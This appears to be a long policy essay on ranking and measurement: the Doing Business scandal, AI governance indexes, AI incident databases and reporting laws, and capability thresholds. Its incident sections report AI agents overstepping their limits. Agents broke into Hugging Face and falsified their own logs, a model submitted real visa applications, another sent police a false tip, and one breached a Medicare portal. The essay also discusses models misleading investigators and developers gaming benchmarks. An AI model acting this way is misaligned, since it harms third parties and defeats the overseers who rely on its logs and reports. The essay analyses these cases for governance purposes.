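The Bank changed China's data while it was asking its member countries for more capital and expecting China to play a key part. On 16 October 2017, a manager approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. According to the investigators, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, then took charge of the problem and ruled out that option for political reasons. A small group instead looked for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, which returned China to its rank from the year before.

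The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (ClickOnDetroit, 2021) reported that Georgieva disagreed with their findings. By then she was head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the job, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

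The 2020 changes had different motives. The investigators concluded that a senior official, Simeon Djankov, probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking covered. He said the idea had come from two colleagues, who denied it. He also distrusted Azerbaijan's government, which he suspected of influencing the experts who answered the questionnaires. He maintained that leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms was correct, although the team had checked the data and confirmed most of them.

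In most of the earlier cases, the people being measured distorted the figures, but in Doing Business the publisher did, despite having several layers of review. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes a three-stage check of each entry, followed by meetings with managers and a Bank-wide review. These checks could catch an analyst's careless mistakes, but not changes made by a senior manager who reopened the data afterwards. Many of the rules about late changes were unwritten, and staff feared losing their jobs if they objected. According to NDTV, an internal audit reported that management had pressured nine of 15 staff.

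### The end of the ranking and the start of B-READY

Reviewers had criticised the Doing Business ranking long before the scandal. A 2008 evaluation faulted its small pool of experts and sudden jumps in rank, and in 2013 an independent panel recommended dropping it. The World Bank's managers refused, arguing that the ranking drew attention to reform and that somebody else would produce one if the Bank stopped.

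Alfaro and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2021. They wanted the Bank to keep collecting the data, ask real firms about their experience and publish the indicators separately. They also wanted it to stop selling advice to some countries on how to improve their rank, which they called "an apparent conflict of interest", as Bloomberg (2021) reported. They accepted that others might build rankings from the data, but expected the Bank and its borrowers to take those rankings less seriously. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) went further and discontinued the whole report, citing the need for trust in its research.

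Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies. It combines expert questionnaires with surveys of firms. Each economy gets separate scores for its regulatory framework, its public services and how efficiently both work in practice, but no overall rank. A government that shortens a procedure only on paper can still raise its regulatory score, but it will find it harder to raise its efficiency score if firms report the same delays as before.

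### How weights decide a rank

Indexes of AI policy already cover most of the world. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index includes 195 governments and that the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI draws on 68,138 data points from 135 countries and jurisdictions. The readiness index measures whether a government can use AI for public benefit, so a strong technology sector improves a country's result. A high rank doesn't show that AI companies in that country have any enforceable safety duties.

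Prabhakar and colleagues propose a narrower score, based on what a country's laws, strategies and official guidance provide. An evaluator marks each item from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), and the marks feed into five categories that normally count for 20 per cent each. Suppose Country A has strict laws but an understaffed regulator, while Country B has a well-funded regulator but relies mostly on voluntary guidance:

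| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | 4 | 3 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 2 | 4 |
| Scope | 4 | 3 |
| Rights | 5 | 2 |
| Social and economic benefit | 2 | 4 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **3.40** | **3.20** |
| **Total with 40% on effectiveness, 15% on each of the rest** | **3.05** | **3.40** |

Country A ranks above the other country under equal weights and below it under the second set of weights, although neither country has changed a law or hired an inspector. If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, the order reverses when effectiveness has a weight above about 27 per cent.

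Equal weighting is also a choice, but nobody can adjust it after seeing the rankings. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare any other weights before they start, and to publish the equal-weight result as well. The researchers have not yet applied the full framework to any country, so it is unclear how closely two evaluators would agree.

### A readiness assessment without weights

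The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses no weights. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its report examines how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. Researchers answered yes or no to 130 factual questions about each country, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. The report groups the questions under 22 indicators, and the indicators under six dimensions, such as verification and compliance.

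For each indicator, a fixed rule converts the answers into a tier: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. A country with a law on incident reporting gets at least a B. To reach A, it also needs an official reporting channel and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. Only six of the 24 countries reached A or S. The report does not combine the tiers into country scores, and it lists countries alphabetically within income groups. A newspaper could still publish a ranking by counting each country's top tiers.

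The rules are stricter for some indicators than for others, which affects the report's main finding that countries are better at building institutions than at controlling AI in use. Sixteen countries reached A or S for setting standards, but only five for controlling deployment. A country can get an A for standards by publishing some, joining the relevant international committee and having a plan for more. For deployment control, an A requires that a regulator has actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator has strong powers but no occasion to use them can't score above B. If governments competed on this indicator, regulators would have a reason to look for a system to suspend.

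### Scoring AI companies' safety frameworks

Companies receive scores too. Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

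A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The youth of the field can't fully explain the low scores, since at least one company had already made each of the stronger commitments. The gap was widest for governance, such as who can overrule a decision to release a model. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their word.

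### Whether documents stand in for practice

All three projects work mainly from published documents, and a government or company can usually improve a document faster than it can change what its staff do. Prabhakar and colleagues concede that their framework favours whatever can be documented. It could underrate an effective regulator with few published rules and give a high mark to a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces. Stelling and colleagues also warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could have reached 54 per cent by copying its competitors' best promises.

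However, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but also to make those promises vaguer, which would lower their scores.

The main argument for using public documents is that outsiders can check the result. Stelling and colleagues give a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. They also expect public scores to put pressure on companies that worry about recruitment or relations with regulators. The World Internet Conference's researchers recorded a document and web address for each judgement. These records matter because the writing team came from Chinese institutions and China is one of the countries assessed. Interviews might reveal more about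 practice, but officials and companies would control much of the evidence.

Some governments also publish more evidence than others. The World Internet Conference counts an indicator as a "no" if its researchers found no evidence, though it warns that the arrangement may still exist. Prabhakar and colleagues instead let evaluators mark an item "not scorable", leave it out of the average and report how much they could score. Leaving items out is fairer to a country whose documents are hard to find or translate, but a government could exploit it by making information about its weakest areas hard to find.

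### Expert reports that rank nobody

Governments can also draw on expert reports that give no scores. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Its second edition appeared in 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

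These reports don't rank countries, so governments have less reason to interfere with the evidence. They could still lobby over who writes the reports or how a passage is worded. The experts can also say when evidence is weak or when they disagree, which a single score hides.

As the World Bank's managers feared, a report without a ranking attracts less press coverage and embarrasses nobody into acting. A minister also cannot learn from a review of research on AI risks which reporting law or testing body the country lacks. The World Internet Conference's separate indicators can help identify these gaps, provided officials treat a low tier as a reason to investigate and do not set a higher one as a target.

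## AI incident databases and reporting laws

A country can score well for having a law on AI incident reporting even if the law covers few incidents, and the laws in force in December 2026 cover very few. Most of what governments and the public know about harm from AI therefore comes from news stories, which volunteers and software collect in public databases.

### Where the public trackers get their cases

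The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles and occasionally court filings or social media posts. Human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom send in stories they happen to read. Sean McGregor, the database's founder, explains on its website that companies repeat one another's mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of them.

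The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates the work. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, where an AI system contributed to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had over six times as many incidents as the volunteer database, partly because it counts some more than once. It groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months later can appear as a new incident. It also includes general articles about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries, but only four distinct cases after removing duplicates and general articles.

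MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each report in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. An official can use it to find all the database's fraud cases, for example, but the tracker collects no cases of its own, so it will lack any that the database's volunteers missed.

Companies report few AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the volunteer and OECD databases with a third, and matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' filings to American investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves.

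Mengesha's co-authors include people who build these tools, among them McGregor and two researchers from MIT FutureTech, the group behind the MIT tracker. Mengesha and the co-authors warn against reading a rising count as rising danger, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and how readily they report problems. They also warn that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms.

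The trackers count different events. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD lists these separately as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025.

### Six stages between an event and a count

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a database. Suppose that AI systems cause 10,000 harmful incidents one year and 8,000 the next, while the public learns more about AI:

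| Stage | What has to happen | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| | An AI system causes harm | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 50%, leaving 5,000 | 60%, leaving 4,800 |
| Attribution | They recognise that AI caused it | 40%, leaving 2,000 | 50%, leaving 2,400 |
| Recording | Somebody makes and keeps a record | 50%, leaving 1,000 | 50%, leaving 1,200 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 20%, leaving 200 | 30%, leaving 360 |
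| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50%, leaving 100 | 50%, leaving 180 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 80%, leaving 80 | 80%, leaving 144 |

The number of recorded incidents has risen by 80 per cent, even though harm has fallen by a fifth. No stage improved by more than ten percentage points, but the improvements multiply, so an incident in the second year is 2.25 times as likely to reach the database as one in the first year (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.5).

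Some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to be recorded in an incident database. If a self-driving car kills someone, a regulator investigates and newspapers report it. If a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly marks down people from certain postcodes, each applicant sees only one refusal and may never learn that software was responsible. A database with many crashes and few unfair refusals is therefore poor evidence that crashes are the bigger problem.

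Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a steady bias affects both years equally. The Los Angeles police made the same argument about misclassified crimes. In both cases, the argument fails if the bias changes, and the bias in AI incident counts probably changed in 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into another company's systems, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Part of any rise in the count after July 2026 will therefore come from companies checking their records.

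Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 20 are on both, then the first list caught half of the incidents on the second. If it also caught half of all incidents, there were about 120:

total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The method is less useful for AI databases because they draw on many of the same news stories. If those shared stories raised the overlap from 20 incidents to 35, the estimate would fall to 69, and officials would think they had found nearly everything. A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on the news, such as a survey of businesses that use AI. Victim surveys provide a similar check on police records.

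### The missing denominator

An incident count also has to be divided by the amount of AI use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, so AI could have caused more incidents that year even if it had become much safer.

Suppose that people in the example above gave AI systems 100 million tasks in the first year and 300 million in the second. The true rate fell from 100 incidents per million tasks to 27, or by 73 per cent. An official who divides the database's count by the number of tasks would find a fall from 0.8 to 0.48 recorded incidents per million tasks, or 40 per cent. This calculation gets the direction right but understates the fall because reporting also improved. If companies had become more secretive, it would have overstated the fall.

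Mengesha and colleagues tried this with real data on American chatbot users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. To estimate the true numbers, the researchers combined figures on how many people used chatbots with OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occurred and how often its models responded badly:

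| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold and estimated harm rose by about two-thirds, while risk per conversation fell by almost half. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59 per cent chance that risk per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10 per cent chance that it was rising. They could not tell in the remaining cases.

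The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and it relies on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. The total matters as well as the rate, because 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

For deliberate attacks, there is often no reliable count of total attempts to use as a denominator, because attackers do not disclose the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

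### What companies must report

Governments can require companies to hand over information that would never reach a newspaper. Four sets of rules apply to the developers of the most capable models, or soon will:

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | White House process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incident, usually involving death or injury | Essentially the same as California | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents |
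| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New state office | Federal officials, through a system still being designed |
| Publication | None required | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No public disclosure required | None announced |
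| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None specified |

The EU AI Act's reporting rule for general-purpose models covers those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A separate rule requires reports on high-risk systems to go to national authorities, and nobody has to combine the two sets of reports.

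California's definition has four parts, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*: harm from a catastrophic risk, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

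An incident report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Companies can amend the report later. The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

New York's shorter deadline and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Matias and Zhang criticise New York for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Many AI agents run on cheaper models that anyone can download, and the original developer can't see what happens after the download.

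The White House process is much less settled. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created in September 2026, said in October that reporting was a national security obligation but named no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

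Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance that month. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions nobody instructed it to take. An incident can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. This definition is much wider than California's.

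### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Identifying the source of the attack therefore depended on the developer.

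At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the law's definition of a reportable incident did not apply. The deception clause fits better, because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but it also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could also argue that the evaluation exception applied, although OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty.

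OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the attack does not clearly fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

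New York's law, despite its tighter deadline, would probably not have captured the breach either, because it uses essentially the same definition as California's.

SB 53's main purpose was to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Yet Fischer and Presta found that by the end of November, no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the threshold in these state laws. California's first yearly summary could therefore include none of these cases, and a reader might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

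### The visa forms

In Anthropic's case, which involved no break-in, the company had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

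Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, five months after the first application. The next day, Anthropic published a report on several incidents without naming the systems involved, and the White House task force declared that reporting was mandatory. The applications caused no injuries or damage, so they fall well outside California's definition and almost certainly outside the EU's. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance.

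A deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to speed up another of Anthropic's reports. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before discovery, before a company under SB 53 would have had anything to report. Such deadlines can even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for the dates of both the event and its discovery, and treating a long gap between them as a fault in the company's monitoring.

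Once a company has discovered an incident, whom it tells also matters. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A duty to send a short first notice to a named office would have addressed both the delay and the choice of recipient.

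### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI proposed changes to the American state laws and the EU regime. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, most of which correspond to a stage at which reports get lost:

| Proposal | What it would improve |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | Scope |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Scope |
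| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Attribution |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Recording |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Disclosure |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Learning after the report |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share lessons | Learning after the report |

Recent events most strongly support covering tests and internal use, because both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications happened during testing. The objection is that testers try to make models misbehave, so a company that had to report every success would have a reason to test less. A rule could avoid this by covering only tests that affect someone outside the company or in which the model defeats a control the company was relying on.

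Volume is a bigger problem for near misses. Suppose a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and its safeguards block a forbidden action in one task out of 100,000. That makes 36,500 blocked actions a year. At an hour per report, the company would need about 20 full-time staff to write the reports, and the government would need staff to read them. Companies might also report everything to avoid a fine, which would make the important cases harder to find.

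NASA handles the volume of aviation reports by analysing only some in full. An AI agency could ask for individual reports only when a safeguard failed and something else prevented the harm, and ask for just a total count of routine blocks. The federal guidance sets a similar limit by counting an event as a near miss only if it created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies could report less serious cases through a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discuss how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

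Tracing agents and keeping data are less visible reforms, but investigations depend on them. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents' developer, it could have contacted OpenAI at once. However, someone who downloads a model and runs it to commit crimes will not label its agents. Full records also contain users' private conversations, so the rules would need to limit who can see them and how long companies keep them. And because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own logs, companies have to store the records where a model can't change them, as the federal guidance recommends.

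The case for independent investigation rests partly on the limits to what OpenAI let outsiders examine. It gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to material covering 18 days from 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. An airline, by contrast, cannot choose which days accident investigators examine. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. GovAI says that limited, voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

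Companies can reasonably object that a full investigation exposes trade secrets and security weaknesses. Investigators could see these in confidence and leave them out of the published report. It may be harder to find investigators who are both competent and independent, since much of the expertise is in the companies or in groups that need their cooperation. Matias and Zhang want strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

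A safe harbour is the hardest of the proposals to design because, as Hoefer points out, the details that help prevent the next incident, such as what engineers knew and when, could also help someone prosecute or sue the company. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House task force advised federal agencies in November to limit for 12 months the liability of companies that report incidents. Trout and colleagues propose combining compulsory disclosure of severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's.

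Protection from penalties and anonymity are both harder to apply to AI companies than to pilots. A company might use the protection to cover a deliberate decision, such as skipping a safeguard. A narrower version could reduce the penalty for promptly reported accidents while still letting victims sue and regulators gather other evidence. Anonymity is also weak when only a few companies build such models. Many readers could guess the company from any detailed account of an incident in California's summary, but other developers would need those details to learn from it. GovAI's proposal to share lessons across the industry therefore needs a confidential channel between developers as well as a public summary.

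Each new duty adds to the burden of reporting to several governments on different deadlines. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as its own, so one report could satisfy both governments. No such federal standard existed when the White House task force met in October.

### If incident counts became a company's score

The laws do not rank companies by their incidents, but a newspaper, an insurer or a government buyer could do so as soon as company totals became public. Suppose Company A has 200 incidents in a year, discovers 80 per cent of them and reports half of those it discovers. Company B has 400, discovers 20 per cent and reports a quarter:

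Company A: 200 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 80

Company B: 400 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 20

Company B has twice as many incidents as Company A but reports a quarter as many, so the ranking would show it as safer. Company A could quickly overtake Company B in the ranking by cutting its own monitoring team. It could also classify borderline events as expected test behaviour, or wait to report an attack until a victim proves where it came from.

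Dividing incidents by use would not solve this, because the company also supplies the usage figure. A company with 40 incidents in 10 million tasks has a rate of 4 per million. If it adds 10 million automatic weather queries, its rate falls to about 2 per million without any change in safety.

Evidence from other industries suggests that public disclosure can still help. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, though a mining injury is probably harder to overlook than an AI agent submitting a form on someone else's website. The cybersecurity result they describe is less encouraging. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but that link weakened after American regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies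 began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure.

A fairer test of a company's candour would measure what share of the incidents discovered by outsiders the company had already reported. Researchers tested hospital reporting this way, by checking it against patients' notes. A company could not raise its score by filing hundreds of trivial reports or by ignoring incidents that outsiders later find. It could still raise its score by making its systems harder for outsiders to examine, so the regulator would also have to protect outsiders' access.

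## Capability measures proposed as limits on AI development

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. Measuring what a model can do, or what went into training it, might let governments and companies act sooner, by requiring tests or halting training before a model becomes dangerous. Four measures could serve this purpose:

| Measure | What it records | When the figure is known | Response |
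|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | Roughly, before training starts | Legal duties in the EU and California |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One score from many tests | After training | None in law |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | After training | None in law |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts text | During the first stage of training | Proposed limit shared by companies |

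Companies advertise high test scores, so they have had reasons to raise them. If any of these scores were used as a limit, with a high score leading to an inspection or a ban, companies would benefit from a low score instead.

### Training compute

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training.

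Compute has a practical advantage over the other measures because a developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, so a regulator can act before the model exists. The model also can't affect the figure by behaving differently during testing.

The link between compute and ability weakens as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. Matching a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ operations in three years and 5 × 10²⁵ in four. The later model would then be below California's line, although it could do everything the original could.

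The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law. Many took far fewer, and the models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier. A developer with one model above the threshold would still come under the law, but the duties tied to each new frontier model would not apply to its smaller models. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of them.

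Lowering California's threshold would cover these models again, along with weaker ones from less efficient developers. Neither law counts the computing power a finished model uses when it reasons for longer before answering, which can also improve its results.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Models soon outgrow any single benchmark, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes its method as item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form:

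expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose Model A scores 88 per cent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, so its ability is 2. Model B scores 95 per cent on the same benchmark, so its ability is 3. Model B also scores 50 per cent on a hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3. Model C is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 4. The index places Model C two points above Model A even though they were not tested on the same benchmark.

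That comparison depends entirely on Model B. With few shared tests, the two ends of the scale are only loosely connected. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares so few results with the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the explainer's page on *Epoch AI*. A law that set a limit of 150 would have to specify whose index to use and who could add or remove benchmarks.

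An overall score also doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers' safety frameworks specify such capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model could have this capability despite an unremarkable overall score if it was strong in biology and weak elsewhere.

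### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expresses ability as a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do each task, then fits a curve to predict a model's chance of success from that length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model that completes 90 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 64-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours, though the model itself may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

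*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

An official could easily understand a time-horizon limit of, say, 24 hours, but METR's revisions show that its estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks and statistics. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would take a model from 27 hours to under 22, putting it back below a 24-hour limit.

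A developer could also influence its test score by choosing what to train on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version of the test had only six tasks that took people between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that METR had published descriptions of its tasks. A developer could therefore train on such contests to raise its model's time horizon, or leave them out to stay below a limit.

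METR gives several reasons why capabilities are getting harder to measure. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set from January as nearly saturated by the end of the winter. When a model completes almost every task, its score depends mostly on a few failures and on the statistician's assumptions about tasks longer than any in the set. METR has since added longer tasks, but somebody has to estimate how long each would take a person, and those estimates become slower and more expensive to produce as the tasks get longer.

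Some important work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models improve fastest on tasks with answers a computer can check, because developers can reward correct answers automatically. A time horizon based on such tasks may therefore overstate how well a model would manage open-ended research, and a limit based on it might take effect too early.

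### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss doesn't need a set of tasks. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining they learn to estimate the probability of each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token in a sample of text, a researcher looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results:

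loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the loss, which researchers often call "log-perplexity". The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 3.2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about three equally likely tokens.

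A model with lower loss is usually better, but not always. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and it is right every time if it picks the most likely token. Another model gives the right token 0.99 nine times out of ten, but on the tenth it gives 0.45 to the right token and 0.55 to a wrong one. It is wrong one time in ten, but its loss is only 0.09 because it gives the right token such a high probability the rest of the time.

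### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

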